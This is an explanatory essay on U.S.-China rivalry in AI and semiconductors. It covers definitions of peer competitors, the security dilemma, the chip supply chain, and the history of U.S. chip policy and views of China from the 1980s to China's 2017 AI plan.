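# U.S.-China technology competition in AI and chips, and the view of China as a military peer

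## What a peer competitor is, and why chips matter

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies and lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI). They compete over AI systems and over semiconductors, or chips, the pieces of silicon whose circuits do AI's calculations. For a long time the U.S. government treated most of this competition as commercial, except where goods had obvious military uses. Since 2022 it has restricted which AI chips may go to China, citing fears that they will strengthen the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

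That fear depends as much on beliefs about China as on beliefs about chips. Japanese and German firms buy the same hardware, and few people in Washington mind. The policy therefore raises the questions of when a rival's technology becomes a military threat and what follows once a government calls it one. These questions are difficult partly because American officials describe China as a "peer", a "near-peer" or a "pacing challenge", sometimes mixing such terms in a single speech, even though they imply different things about China's strength.

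### Peer, near-peer, pacing challenge

*The Emergence of Peer Competitors* (Szayna, Byman and colleagues, 2001), a study by the research institute RAND for the U.S. Army, gives the most careful definition of a peer competitor. Under this definition, a peer has the power and the motive to sustain a global confrontation with the United States, at a level where the outcome of a conflict is in doubt even if the United States mobilizes its resources effectively and promptly.

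Each part of that definition excludes some countries. The condition about power excludes small hostile states such as North Korea, which has nuclear weapons but a smaller economy than any American state. The condition about motive excludes strong friends. War on the Rocks' *Competitors, Adversaries, or Enemies?* gives the example of Japan in the 1980s, which was a fierce economic competitor but also a treaty ally. Global scale excludes a country that dominates its own region but can do little beyond it. Staying power excludes a country that can deliver a shock but then weakens. Imperial Japan in 1941 is perhaps the nearest historical case, since it overran much of the western Pacific in six months but could never match American shipyards after that. Finally, the outcome must be in doubt even if the United States marshals its resources, which excludes an opponent that could win only because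 Washington hesitated.

"Near-peer" has not been defined as carefully as "peer competitor." RealClearWorld's *China Is No Longer a “Near-Peer” Competitor With U.S* (2023) observed that the term, as commonly used, suggests a state with similar capabilities that is never quite an equal. A workable definition is a state that approaches the peer level in some regions or some kinds of force, but not in all. The label describes strength and is little guide to the likelihood of war. In *What’s the Potential for Conflict with China*, Dobbins, Gompert and colleagues (2012) expected China to become a near-peer but judged armed conflict unlikely, so long as the United States kept its power to deter.

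The Pentagon prefers a different kind of term, "pacing challenge". Judging by how officials use it, it seems to mean the rival against which the Pentagon sizes and equips its forces. In *Defining Pacing Threats and Challenges to Homeland Defense and Security*, Carlson, Bouffard and Burke (2024) looked for an official definition and found none, but they did find plenty of inconsistency. In May 2021 Colin Kahl, then the Pentagon's policy chief, said China was the "pacing threat" because no other country could challenge the United States economically, technologically, politically and militarily. In the same talk he also referred to "our peer competitors" (U.S. Department of Defense, *Official Talks DOD Policy Role in Chinese Pacing Threat, Integrated Deterrence*, 2021). Six months later the Pentagon's press secretary, John Kirby, corrected the phrase, saying that China was a pacing challenge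 and *not* a pacing threat, according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

Carlson, Bouffard and Burke propose distinguishing a pacing challenge from a pacing threat by urgency. They define a pacing challenge as one that endangers American influence over the long run without posing an immediate military threat, and a pacing threat as direct and near-term. The distinction is sensible, but they apply it inconsistently. Their article calls China "undeniably" today's foremost pacing threat, then concludes by urging preparation for the day when China might become one. Cobb County Courier's *US leaders view China as a 'pacing threat'* (2025) defines the term differently, requiring a pacing threat to be a near-peer.

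An invented country, Ardania, illustrates the differences. Its economy is two thirds the size of America's, and it has several thousand missiles along its coast and a large submarine fleet, but no bases abroad and very few supply ships. Its government wants American forces out of the surrounding seas and has no particular ambitions elsewhere. Nobody could say with confidence who would win a war within 1,000 kilometres of its shore, but without foreign bases or enough supply ships, its navy would run out of fuel in the Atlantic. Ardania is a near-peer rather than a peer, because it falls short on global scale and arguably on motive too. If the Pentagon buys ships and missiles with Ardania in mind, Ardania is also the pacing challenge. If it then signed an alliance with Washington, it would stop being a pacing challenge but would still have the strength of a near-peer. Conversely, if all of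 America's rivals were weak, the strongest could still be the pacing challenge without being close to America's equal.

Although Ardania is not a peer, a planner could still reasonably prepare as if it were. If the only likely war is off Ardania's coast, the military balance there is what matters. Someone asking whether Ardania could replace the United States as the world's leading power should look at the global balance instead, and would be much less worried. Much of the disagreement about China's military strength comes from some people judging the regional balance while others judge the global one.

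Shatz and Wyne (2018), in *Russia Is a Rogue, Not a Peer*, applied the labels according to what each country could hope to do to the international order, rather than by counting weapons. Economic weight matters more than warheads on that measure. They called China a peer but described Russia as a well-armed rogue state, below even near-peer rank despite its enormous nuclear arsenal.

### One purchase, three framings

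Framing an issue means choosing what kind of problem to treat it as. That choice makes some policies look natural and others unthinkable, often before anyone has examined the evidence. Suppose a Chinese internet company orders 10,000 top-grade AI chips from an American supplier at $30,000 each.

Viewed as trade, this is a $300 million export. The American supplier earns money it can use to design its next chip, and the customer gets a better product than it could buy at home. An official who sees the order this way will think about tariffs, patents and market access, and will expect that blocking the sale would hand the business to a competitor for no obvious gain.

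Viewing the competition as a race means judging the order by its effect on the gap between the two countries, and the 10,000 chips narrow that gap. The American firm's profit matters only because it helps the United States advance faster. People who accept this framing can still disagree about the policy. One can argue that the sale gives away part of the American lead, or that it preserves the lead by keeping Chinese engineers dependent on American hardware.

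An official who sees the order as a military threat will ask who else might use the machines, including whether the company could lend them to the PLA or the government could force it to. The official does not need proof that the buyer has military plans, because a possibility that the seller cannot rule out is already a reason to refuse. This moves the burden of proof from the person who wants to stop the sale to the person who wants to make it.

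All three descriptions of the order are true. The one officials choose determines which facts they consider relevant and which mistakes they most fear making. Their choice can also be correct. If the PLA would train its targeting software on those chips, for example, the trade description is the misleading one.

An essay in War on the Rocks argues that American strategy documents since 2017 have conflated competition with rivalry. It defines competition as the pursuit of incompatible interests, not necessarily by fighting, and rivalry as a contest in which each side tries to undermine the other's capacity to compete. *Closing the Gap between Threat and Rival* similarly criticizes the use of the words "threat" and "competitor", and argues that rivals behave in fundamentally different ways from either. By the essay's definitions, a subsidy for American chip factories is competition, but a ban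 on selling chips to China, whatever its justification, is rivalry because it targets China's capacity to compete.

Szayna and colleagues studied how a dominant power might deal with a "proto-peer", their term for a state that is not yet a peer but could become one. They warned that too confrontational a strategy may turn a neutral country into an enemy, while too conciliatory a strategy may speed a competitor's growth. They used computer models to explore how such encounters could unfold and to test how sensitive the results were to the dominant power's misperceptions. A government that misreads its rival could make either mistake while believing it was being prudent.

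### The security dilemma

Scholars of international politics call this danger of confrontation the "security dilemma", a term John Herz introduced in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Herz argued that because no higher authority protects states from one another, each worries about attack and gathers power to escape the power of others. That makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst in turn, and "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on". Governments can set off this cycle while acting in good faith. Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022) lists the usual examples as building weapons, putting forces on alert and forming alliances.

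Herz made the security dilemma sound nearly inescapable. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when it is more severe and when it is less so. He started from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players would both do well by cooperating, but each is tempted to cheat and afraid of being cheated. He reasoned that cooperation is more likely when being cheated does little harm and cheating brings little gain, when both sides do well under mutual cooperation and badly under mutual hostility, and when each expects the other to cooperate. He thought that two conditions largely determine how likely cooperation is in military affairs.

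One factor is whether attack has the advantage over defence. If territory is easier to take than to hold, a state that fears attack is better off striking first, and its neighbours know that. If defence is easier, a state can protect itself with modest forces and can safely wait.

The other is whether offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones. A country that builds fortresses reveals something about its intentions, because fortresses can't be used to invade a neighbour. Building tank divisions reveals less, because they can be used either to defend a border or to cross it.

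Together these give four possible worlds. The most dangerous is the one where attack has the advantage and offensive weapons look like defensive ones, because even states that want only to be left alone will arm quickly and suspect each other. Where defence has the advantage but the weapons look alike, the dilemma is milder. Where attack has the advantage but offensive weapons are recognisable, peaceful states can show their intentions by not buying them, and an aggressor's purchases give some warning. The safest world is the one where defence has the advantage and defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones.

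AI fits badly into the recognisable half of this scheme. Both AI and the chips it runs on are dual-use, meaning they have civilian and military uses. A missile silo has one purpose and stays in one place, but a processor that trains a chatbot can also sort satellite images of warships, with only a change of software. A satellite can photograph the building that houses the processors but not the calculations inside. Military uses are also hard to divide into offensive and defensive, because a program that finds flaws in computer code helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them.

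Some methods can help separate civilian from military uses of chips. Very large computing sites are difficult to hide because they draw so much electricity, and sellers can attach conditions and ask for inspections. But these methods reveal where the chips are and how many there are, not what they do. Officials who cannot sort chips by purpose may sort them by power instead, and American export rules came to rely heavily on performance thresholds. Such rules restrict hospitals and search engines as well as weapons laboratories, so Chinese leaders can sincerely regard them as an attack on their economy even if Americans sincerely regard them as defensive.

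It is much less clear whether AI favours attack or defence, and the answer probably differs by use, for example between computer hacking and air defence. Jervis's scheme therefore places AI in one of the two worlds where offensive and defensive arms look alike, but doesn't settle whether it is the dangerous one, where attack has the advantage, or the milder one, where defence does.

Charles Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the security dilemma as an explanation of how states with fundamentally compatible goals still end up in competition and even at war. The theory applies to states that act out of fear. If one side actually wants what the other has, restraint may only make it easier to take, and the spiral models that grew out of Jervis's work give poor guidance. People who think American chip policy provokes China and people who think it restrains China mostly disagree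 about whether Beijing's aims are compatible with Washington's, which technical facts about chips can't settle.

### How the world makes AI chips

The argument has practical force because very few companies can make the best chips. Several steps in their production are choke points, meaning so few suppliers control them that denying access stops all the later steps.

Design comes first. An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications at once. Nvidia, a Californian company, dominates the market. AMD sells a competing line, while Google and Amazon design chips for their own use. These firms own no chip factories. One Nvidia H100, a widely used chip that went on sale in 2022, contains 80 billion transistors, the tiny switches that carry out its calculations. That is too many to lay out by hand, so designers depend on specialised software, most of which comes from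 three suppliers with their main operations in the United States.

To print such a design onto silicon, a factory needs a lithography machine, which uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a disc called a wafer. Finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. The finest require extreme ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. Inside the machine, a laser hits tiny droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Each droplet turns to plasma and gives off the light, which very smooth mirrors from the German firm Zeiss direct onto the wafer. Older machines use a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A factory can make quite advanced chips with them by exposing the same layer several times, but this takes longer and produces more defective chips.

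Fabrication turns a wafer into chips through hundreds of steps of coating, printing, etching and cleaning over several months. A new factory costs more than $10 billion, and its value depends as much on its engineers' experience as on its equipment. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) leads by a wide margin and makes the processors for nearly all of Nvidia's AI chips. Only Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States compete with it at the most advanced level.

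High-bandwidth memory supplies the processor with data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. It consists of memory chips stacked on top of each other and mounted beside the processor. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American firm Micron make almost all of it. Joining the memory and processor into one package is delicate work, and TSMC does much of that too.

The finished chips go into data centres, which are warehouses full of computers, with cooling systems and high-speed cabling. The largest draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity. American companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta own many of the biggest, and China's large internet firms also run substantial ones.

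A single chip is of little use for training a leading AI model, and the arithmetic shows why. In 2024 Meta released a model called Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Meta trained it on roughly 15.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. A standard rule of thumb puts the work at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

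An H100 performs about 400 trillion operations a second in practice, so one chip would need about 3,000 years to train the model. The model also would not fit on one chip. At two bytes each, its parameters alone take up 810 gigabytes, ten times the memory of an H100, and training requires several times more than that. Meta used up to 16,000 chips at once. The 10,000 chips in the imaginary Chinese order, if they were H100s, would finish the same job in about 110 days. Leading developers have since trained models that needed considerably more computation.

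People in the field call this total calculating power compute. Slower chips can also supply it, but a buyer needs more of them, along with more electricity and cabling, and the chips spend a growing share of their time waiting for data from each other. A government that controls the supply of the best chips can therefore make its rival's AI slower and more expensive to build, though it is less clear that it can stop the rival from building it.

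No country controls the whole chip supply chain. The United States is strongest in design, but it relies on Dutch machines, Korean memory and, above all, factories in Taiwan. The island is about 130 kilometres from the Chinese mainland at its closest. China claims it as its own territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells Taiwan weapons and leaves open whether American forces would fight for it. The AI industry's most valuable factories are therefore in the place over which the United States and China are most likely to go to war. TSMC has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its leading-edge capacity remains in Taiwan.

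A blockade could halt chip production without damaging a factory, because Taiwan imports nearly all of its fuel and TSMC depends on foreign chemicals, spare parts and technicians. An invader who captured the plants intact might well be unable to run them. A halt in production would immediately hurt American technology firms. It would also hurt Chinese manufacturers that buy Taiwanese chips, which gives Beijing a reason not to disrupt production. American export controls weaken that reason to some degree, because China has less to lose from a halt if it can no longer buy the best Taiwanese chips. It is very hard to judge from outside how Beijing weighs the chips against its political aims for the island.

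## 1986 to 2016: from Japanese chips to a Chinese military rival

Japan, a treaty ally that hosted tens of thousands of American troops, was the first country whose success in chips alarmed the Pentagon. In the 1980s, its firms took over the market for dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that hold a computer's working data. In *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*, Irwin (1996) reports that the American share of that market fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986. Japan's share rose from under 30 percent to about 75 percent over the same years.

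### An ally's memory chips

American chipmakers accused Japanese firms of "dumping", or selling at unfairly low prices, and of keeping foreigners out of the Japanese market. They lobbied hard, and Robert Noyce, the chairman of Intel, reportedly spent a fifth of his time in Washington in the early 1980s, according to Irwin's *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*. American firms made 55 percent of chip sales in Europe but only 11 percent in Japan, which suggested that the Japanese market was closed to them, but they could not identify a current government barrier that explained the gap. Dumping also hurt them less than they claimed, since most of the fall in their 1985 revenue came from a slump in demand that hurt Japanese firms too.

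Under the 1986 semiconductor agreement, Japan's government promised to end dumping. In a secret side letter, it also recognised the American industry's "expectation" that foreign firms would win slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years. Japan's trade ministry pressed companies to cut output but had no legal power to force them, and officials in Washington saw the slow results as bad faith. In April 1987, President Reagan put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million of Japanese imports.

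The agreement helped some of the Japanese firms it was aimed at. Cutting output raised prices, and Japanese companies collected most of the extra profit because they made most of the world's memory chips. Irwin cites reports that they earned $1.2 billion in 1988 on a single type of DRAM. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, concluded that the price floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry, partly because Japanese computer makers could still buy chips cheaply at home. High prices also encouraged South Korean firms, which the agreement did not cover, to enter the memory chip business, which they now lead.

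In February 1987 the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, warned that American chipmakers' loss of commercial sales also threatened the military. *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* argued that American forces relied on better weapons to defeat larger armies, and that those weapons needed better electronics, which in turn needed better chips. To lead in chips, a country had to make them in huge volumes, which only commercial customers could support. American firms were losing those customers, so the technology would soon move abroad and the Pentagon would have to buy it from foreigners. The Pentagon could not prevent this with its own orders, because it accounted for less than 10 percent of world chip sales.

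The panel did not treat Japan as an enemy. Its chairman, Norman Augustine, wrote that blaming foreign misconduct would be a "gross oversimplification", and the panel noted that Japanese firms had invested about 35 percent of their sales in plant and equipment, against 20 percent for their American rivals. It saw the Soviet Union as the military danger and put it about five years behind in chip production. The panel would tolerate buying some parts abroad if American factories could replace them in time. It worried more that the technology might move to places where the Soviets could easily get it.

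An ally's factories could also be vulnerable in a war. *The Uncertain Lifeline*, in Air Force Magazine, relayed a report, which the Pentagon confirmed, that one West German plant made all the high-purity silicon the United States bought for chips in thousands of missile guidance systems. The plant was 30 miles from the Czechoslovak border.

The panel expected other kinds of chips to follow memory overseas, but American firms abandoned memory and flourished in microprocessors. Irwin attributes much of the industry's recovery to that shift and little of it to the trade agreement. The panel's fears about manufacturing equipment proved more accurate. The American share of that market had fallen from over 90 percent in the early 1970s to under 50 percent by 1986, and today the most advanced lithography machines come from the Netherlands.

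The panel's main proposal was a research institute, funded jointly by industry and the Pentagon, to improve how American firms made chips. A group of companies founded such an institute, SEMATECH, in August 1987. Congress approved the Pentagon's participation that December and provided $100 million in each of the first two years, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. According to the National Academies' *Securing the Future* (2003), the panel's report played an important role in the decision to have the Pentagon pay half the cost. McCarten, in *Breaking the Grip of High-Tech Imports*, accepted that dependence was dangerous but thought the military was the wrong institution to address it.

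SEMATECH's success is hard to judge. Its own history, *SEMATECH 1987–1997*, claims that American industry had regained world leadership in chip manufacturing by 1992. In *Federal Research* (1992), GAO expected the consortium to bring American firms level with Japan's but not ahead, and found it unclear how much the consortium had contributed to halting the industry's decline. SEMATECH's board voted in 1994 to do without federal money.

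### The sale of Fairchild

Fujitsu, a Japanese electronics company, agreed in October 1986 to buy 80 percent of Fairchild Semiconductor for about $200 million. Fairchild was the Californian firm where Noyce had developed the first practical integrated circuit, but by then it was losing money and its managers had looked for a buyer. It already had a foreign owner, the French-controlled oil services company Schlumberger, which had bought it in 1979 without opposition.

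Officials disagreed about whether the sale threatened national security. The Los Angeles Times' *The Fairchild Deal* (1987) reported that between 35 and 45 percent of Fairchild's sales went to defence contractors, but that the company did not work directly on classified projects and was not any contractor's only source. One official called the security issue "a red herring". At the Pentagon, Stephen Bryen fought the deal, which he saw as the first of many such takeovers, while Richard Armitage argued that Fujitsu would bring in technology the American military could use.

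Bryen's best argument was that the sale would have left Cray, the leading American supercomputer maker, much more dependent on Fujitsu. Cray bought an essential kind of fast chip from both Fujitsu and Fairchild, and Fujitsu, which also built supercomputers, might withhold its best chips. The National Security Agency, which used Cray's machines, was worried. This was a specific choke point, and it would have been a reasonable concern whatever the buyer's nationality.

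The government never formally blocked the sale of Fairchild to Fujitsu. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, or CFIUS, could study a takeover but had no power to stop one. Fujitsu withdrew in March 1987, after Commerce Secretary Malcolm Baldrige attacked the deal in public and the antitrust review dragged on. An American rival, National Semiconductor, then bought Fairchild for $122 million and received clearance within a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *National Gets OK to Buy Fairchild*.

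In 1988 Congress passed the Exon-Florio Amendment, which gave presidents the power to block a foreign takeover if there is "credible evidence" that the new owner might act in a way that threatens national security and other laws offer no adequate remedy. Congress left "national security" undefined but told presidents to consider the effect on American technological leadership, according to the Institute for International Economics' *The Exon-Florio Amendment* (2006). Fear of Japanese buyers had helped produce the law, but a president first used it against a Chinese buyer. In 1990 George H. W. Bush ordered a Chinese state aerospace company to sell Mamco, a small maker of aircraft parts near Seattle.

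The Japanese episode shows that dependence on a foreign supplier can be enough to cause alarm over technology, even when the supplier is not a military enemy, especially if a struggling industry has its own reasons to describe its losses as a national danger. Japan was the United States' commercial rival in chips, while its military rival was the Soviet Union. American officials later came to see China as both a commercial and a military rival.

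### China enters defence planning

For most of the 1980s the United States treated China as a counterweight to Moscow and sold it some military equipment. Washington suspended arms sales after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the Soviet collapse two years later removed the main reason for the partnership. The two militaries then began planning for a possible conflict with each other over Taiwan.

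In June 1995 Washington let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit Cornell University, where he had studied. Beijing saw this as a step towards recognising Taiwan as a separate country, and the PLA fired missiles into the sea near the island that summer. In March 1996, just before Lee comfortably won Taiwan's first direct presidential election, the PLA fired more, this time close to the island's two main ports. President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area.

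Each side could see the crisis as proof that the other was the aggressor, since Americans believed China had tried to frighten voters with missiles, and Chinese commanders believed the United States had intervened in what Beijing considers a domestic matter. The commanders also saw that they had no reliable way to keep U.S. carriers out. In the following years China bought submarines from Russia, along with destroyers armed with missiles designed to attack large ships, and built up its own missile force opposite Taiwan.

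In its next major review of its forces, the Pentagon was nonetheless relaxed about China. Cohen (1997), in *Report of the Quadrennial Defense Review*, expected no "global peer competitor" before 2015, meaning a country able to challenge the United States militarily around the world, as the Soviet Union had done. After 2015, he wrote, "a regional great power or global peer competitor may emerge". He named candidates only tentatively, writing that Russia and China were "seen by some as having the potential to be such competitors" and that both countries' futures were "quite uncertain".

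Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Projections From the QDR* reported that the Pentagon considered China the most likely peer competitor after 2015, but the Quadrennial Defense Review itself had not ranked China above Russia.

Cohen assumed that the United States would keep military superiority over all current and potential rivals. An analysis by Foreign Policy In Focus contrasted this with the Cold War, when American strategists had sought parity with the Soviet Union. If Washington seeks superiority rather than parity, a rising power's growth becomes a problem sooner, long before that power is a peer.

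Congress was more suspicious of China than the Pentagon was, and it focused on technology. American companies had been launching satellites on cheap Chinese rockets. After some of the rockets failed, engineers from two of the companies, Loral and Hughes, helped investigate, and critics charged that their advice would also improve China's missiles. In 1998 Congress moved commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's much stricter munitions list.

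A House committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, investigated these launches, among other matters. Its public report, published in May 1999, opened by charging that China "has stolen design information on the United States' most advanced thermonuclear weapons". It portrayed Chinese companies, students and visitors as possible channels to the PLA. In a damage assessment, the intelligence agencies agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information through espionage and that this had probably helped its designers, but they found no resulting change in the nuclear forces China had deployed. Scholars at Stanford University criticised the Cox Report for factual errors and unsupported conclusions.

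The satellite rules were an early sign of the drawbacks of strict controls on a commercial technology. They made it much harder to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets, but European manufacturers began advertising satellites with no American parts, which customers could launch wherever they liked. Congress reversed most of the change in a law signed in January 2013 but kept the restrictions on China.

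In 1999 Congress also passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report every year, starting in 2000, on China's strategy and on "the current and probable future course of military-technological development" in the PLA over the next 20 years. Even without exaggeration, an annual report gives officials a reason to collect evidence about one country's forces, and gives newspapers and members of Congress a regular occasion to discuss them.

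Few people in the Pentagon yet expected to fight such a country. Before the 2001 defence review, a study from the Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute warned that a hypothetical "near peer competitor" would be a hard way to justify new weapons when there were few signs of one emerging. The review appeared weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Its discussion of Asia warned of the possibility that "a military competitor with a formidable resource base will emerge in the region". The review did not name the competitor, but few countries fitted the description.

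The 2006 review judged that, of the major and emerging powers, China had "the greatest potential to compete militarily with the United States" and could field disruptive technologies that might, over time, offset traditional American advantages. Nine years earlier, the Pentagon had reported only a possibility that "some" saw in two countries, without giving a judgement of its own. The 2006 review still did not call China a peer, and it placed China among countries "at strategic crossroads" whose choices the United States could still influence.

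In January 2007 China used a missile to destroy one of its own old weather satellites about 860 kilometres above the Earth, leaving thousands of pieces of debris in orbit. American forces relied on satellites to navigate, communicate and guide weapons, and Cohen had warned in 1997 that opponents might exploit this reliance. The test showed that China could hit a satellite in low orbit, and it was a concrete example of the disruptive technologies described in 2006.

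### The case for engagement

For most of these years, official American policy was to engage China by drawing it into trade, diplomacy and international institutions in the hope of shaping its behaviour. The 1997 review that raised the prospect of a peer competitor also committed the United States to engaging China and encouraging it to act as "a responsible member of the international community". The following year the Department of Defense (1998) listed closer military ties with China among its achievements.

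Supporters of engagement argued that a China that grew rich through trade would have much to lose from war, and that membership of international bodies would give it a stake in their rules. They also argued that private business might loosen the Communist Party's hold on society. Clinton made this argument in 2000, when he urged Congress to grant China permanent normal trade relations before it joined the World Trade Organization. A more defensive argument was that China's intentions were unsettled and that treating it as an enemy could make it hostile, as Szayna and colleagues warned about proto-peers in general.

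Critics of engagement feared that it would only strengthen a rival. The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 2001 that a rich China would seek to dominate Asia whatever its form of government, because any great power in its position would do the same.

American governments traded with China and encouraged it to become a "responsible stakeholder", as Deputy Secretary of State Robert Zoellick put it in 2005. They also strengthened alliances and kept large forces in the western Pacific in case engagement failed. This approach made sense while nobody knew how China would turn out, but Beijing could see both policies, and Chinese officials who distrusted the United States readily concluded that the alliances and forces reflected its real intentions.

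The later record partly supports both sides. China avoided major war and became deeply involved in the world economy, but it did not become more democratic, and its military spending grew rapidly along with its economy. The record cannot settle the argument because it does not show what would have happened under a more hostile American policy.

### Missiles against aircraft carriers

American planners used the term anti-access/area denial, or A2/AD, for China's answer to the carriers. Anti-access means keeping an opponent's forces from reaching a region, for example by striking its air bases. Area denial means making it dangerous for them to operate there. The 1997 review had warned in general terms about enemies who might "delay or deny" American access to critical facilities, and the 2001 review made defeating such methods a formal goal.

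The best-known weapon of this kind is the DF-21D, a Chinese ballistic missile designed to hit ships at a range of about 1,500 kilometres. Ordinary ballistic missiles attack fixed targets, but a carrier moving at 30 knots can travel about 11 kilometres during the DF-21D's roughly 12-minute flight, so aiming at its last known position is not enough. The missile will miss unless satellites, aircraft or long-range radar first find the ship, a communications network passes its position to the launcher, and the warhead locates the ship again and steers towards it.

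The attacker still has some important advantages. A carrier costs many times as much as a missile, and in the 2010s its strike aircraft could not reach the Chinese coast from outside the missile's range without refuelling in the air. American air bases in Japan cannot move, and their positions are well known. China can also fire many missiles at once, forcing the defenders to use up expensive interceptors. The United States could try to destroy the launchers before they fired, but that would mean bombing the mainland of a nuclear power, a serious escalation.

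Experts disagreed about how far China could deny access. Stephen Biddle and Ivan Oelrich argued in 2016 that long-range strikes at sea depend on radar aircraft that an opponent can shoot down, and that China could reliably control only the area within about 400 to 600 kilometres of territory it held. That area includes Taiwan but not most of the Pacific. In their analysis, China somewhat resembled Ardania, the invented near-peer that is formidable near home and much weaker elsewhere.

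A2/AD also illustrates the security dilemma. The same missiles that protect China's coastal cities from attack can keep the United States from helping Taiwan during an invasion.

### The Third Offset Strategy

The Pentagon could not expect to match the number of missiles China could use near its own coast, so it looked for technology that would offset that advantage, as it had twice before. In the 1950s it relied on nuclear weapons to offset the Soviet advantage in troops. From the 1970s it developed precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors for the same purpose. By the 2010s China and Russia had acquired many of these technologies too.

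Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for a third offset in November 2014. His list of promising fields included robotics, autonomous systems and the analysis of very large data sets. The following year his deputy, Robert Work, put AI and autonomy at the centre of the effort. Work wanted machines that could detect patterns in intelligence, help commanders choose between options, fly alongside crewed aircraft and keep weapons working when an enemy jammed their communications. Part of the appeal against A2/AD was speed, since software might sort incoming missiles from decoys and assign interceptors faster than any human crew. Cheap unmanned aircraft could also enter areas too dangerous for carriers.

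This was largely the reasoning of the 1987 panel, with Chinese missiles in place of Soviet armies. Better technology had to make up for an opponent's numbers, and it again depended on a chip industry that the military could not sustain by itself. Commercial companies were ahead of the Pentagon in AI and sold their products around the world, so a rival could buy the same hardware and an advantage built on it would be difficult to keep. Once military planners expected AI to decide battles, Chinese orders for advanced processors were harder to regard as ordinary trade.

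Chinese investors were meanwhile trying to buy American chip companies, and Fairchild was again a target. In early 2016 it rejected a bid of $21.70 a share from a group that included a Chinese state-owned company, because it feared that American regulators would block the deal, according to AJOT's *Fairchild Rejection Shows China Breakups Come at a Cost*. That December, President Obama stopped a Chinese group from acquiring the American business of Aixtron, a German maker of chip equipment, using the power that the first Fairchild affair had helped create.

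In January 2017 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of scientists and business leaders, published a report on keeping the American lead in semiconductors. The council was responding to plans China made in 2014 and 2015 to build a domestic chip industry with more than $100 billion of government-directed money. The advisers concluded that Chinese policies distorted markets, reduced American market share and "put U.S. national security at risk". The first two complaints could have come from the earlier dispute with Japan, but the security concern was now about a supplier that the Pentagon also regarded as a potential military opponent.

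They still proposed mainly to outcompete China. The United States would reduce the danger from Chinese industrial policy only "if it innovates faster", they wrote, and they recommended more research, better conditions for American producers and ambitious projects to develop new kinds of computing. They also supported closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and coordination with allies on export controls, but they did not propose to halt China's progress in chips altogether. The report came out two weeks before Obama left office, so it was left to Donald Trump to decide how much to rely on faster innovation and how much on restricting China.

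## 2017 to 2021: rivalry with China becomes official policy

Trump had campaigned against China mainly over trade, and in his first months in office his officials complained mostly about subsidies, market barriers and stolen patents. By January 2018 the Pentagon ranked competition with China and Russia above terrorism, and that August Congress rewrote the rules on exports and foreign investment, mainly with China in mind. Americans had several reasons to take a harder view of China, including its bases on artificial islands in the South China Sea and its years of computer espionage. Much of the new alarm in technology policy drew on a Chinese government plan for AI and a study of venture capital by a small Pentagon office in Silicon Valley.

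### AlphaGo and the Chinese AI plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go. The game originated in China well over two thousand years ago, and a huge Chinese audience followed the match. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, 3–0. Chinese authorities stopped live broadcasts of that match. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's business in China, later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that frightened Americans into spending more on science. Some PLA officers also took an interest, because a program that could outplan a champion in a game of territory and encirclement might one day advise a commander.

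The Sputnik story is probably too simple. Chinese ministries had already issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016, and the government finished its much larger national plan on 8 July 2017, only six weeks after Ke Jie's last game. His match came too late to have prompted the plan. The 2016 match may have helped prompt it. Two professors who had advised the government on AI told the New York Times that the 2016 match made a deep impression on Chinese politicians.

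The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan set goals in three steps, which appear as follows in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion.

| Year | Goal for the technology | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
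| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory; some technologies lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | World-leading overall; China is the world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

American readers mostly remembered the last row. The plan is much less about war than its reputation in Washington suggests. It covers courts, fish farms, hospitals and care for the elderly at length, and gives companies the leading role in choosing technical approaches. Defence comes up in several places but has only one short section of its own, on "military-civilian integration". There the State Council called for regular contact among universities, companies and the arms industry, and for AI to support "command and decision-making", war-gaming and military equipment. It wanted technology to flow in both directions, so that defence research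 would also feed civilian products.

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan also acknowledged that China lacked major original results in areas including basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Its stated justification was partly that the major developed countries already treated AI as a means to "protect national security". Chinese planners had looked abroad and concluded that they needed a national strategy, and American officials concluded the same after reading China's. Planning documents alone can evidently start Herz's circle of insecurity, before either side has built anything.

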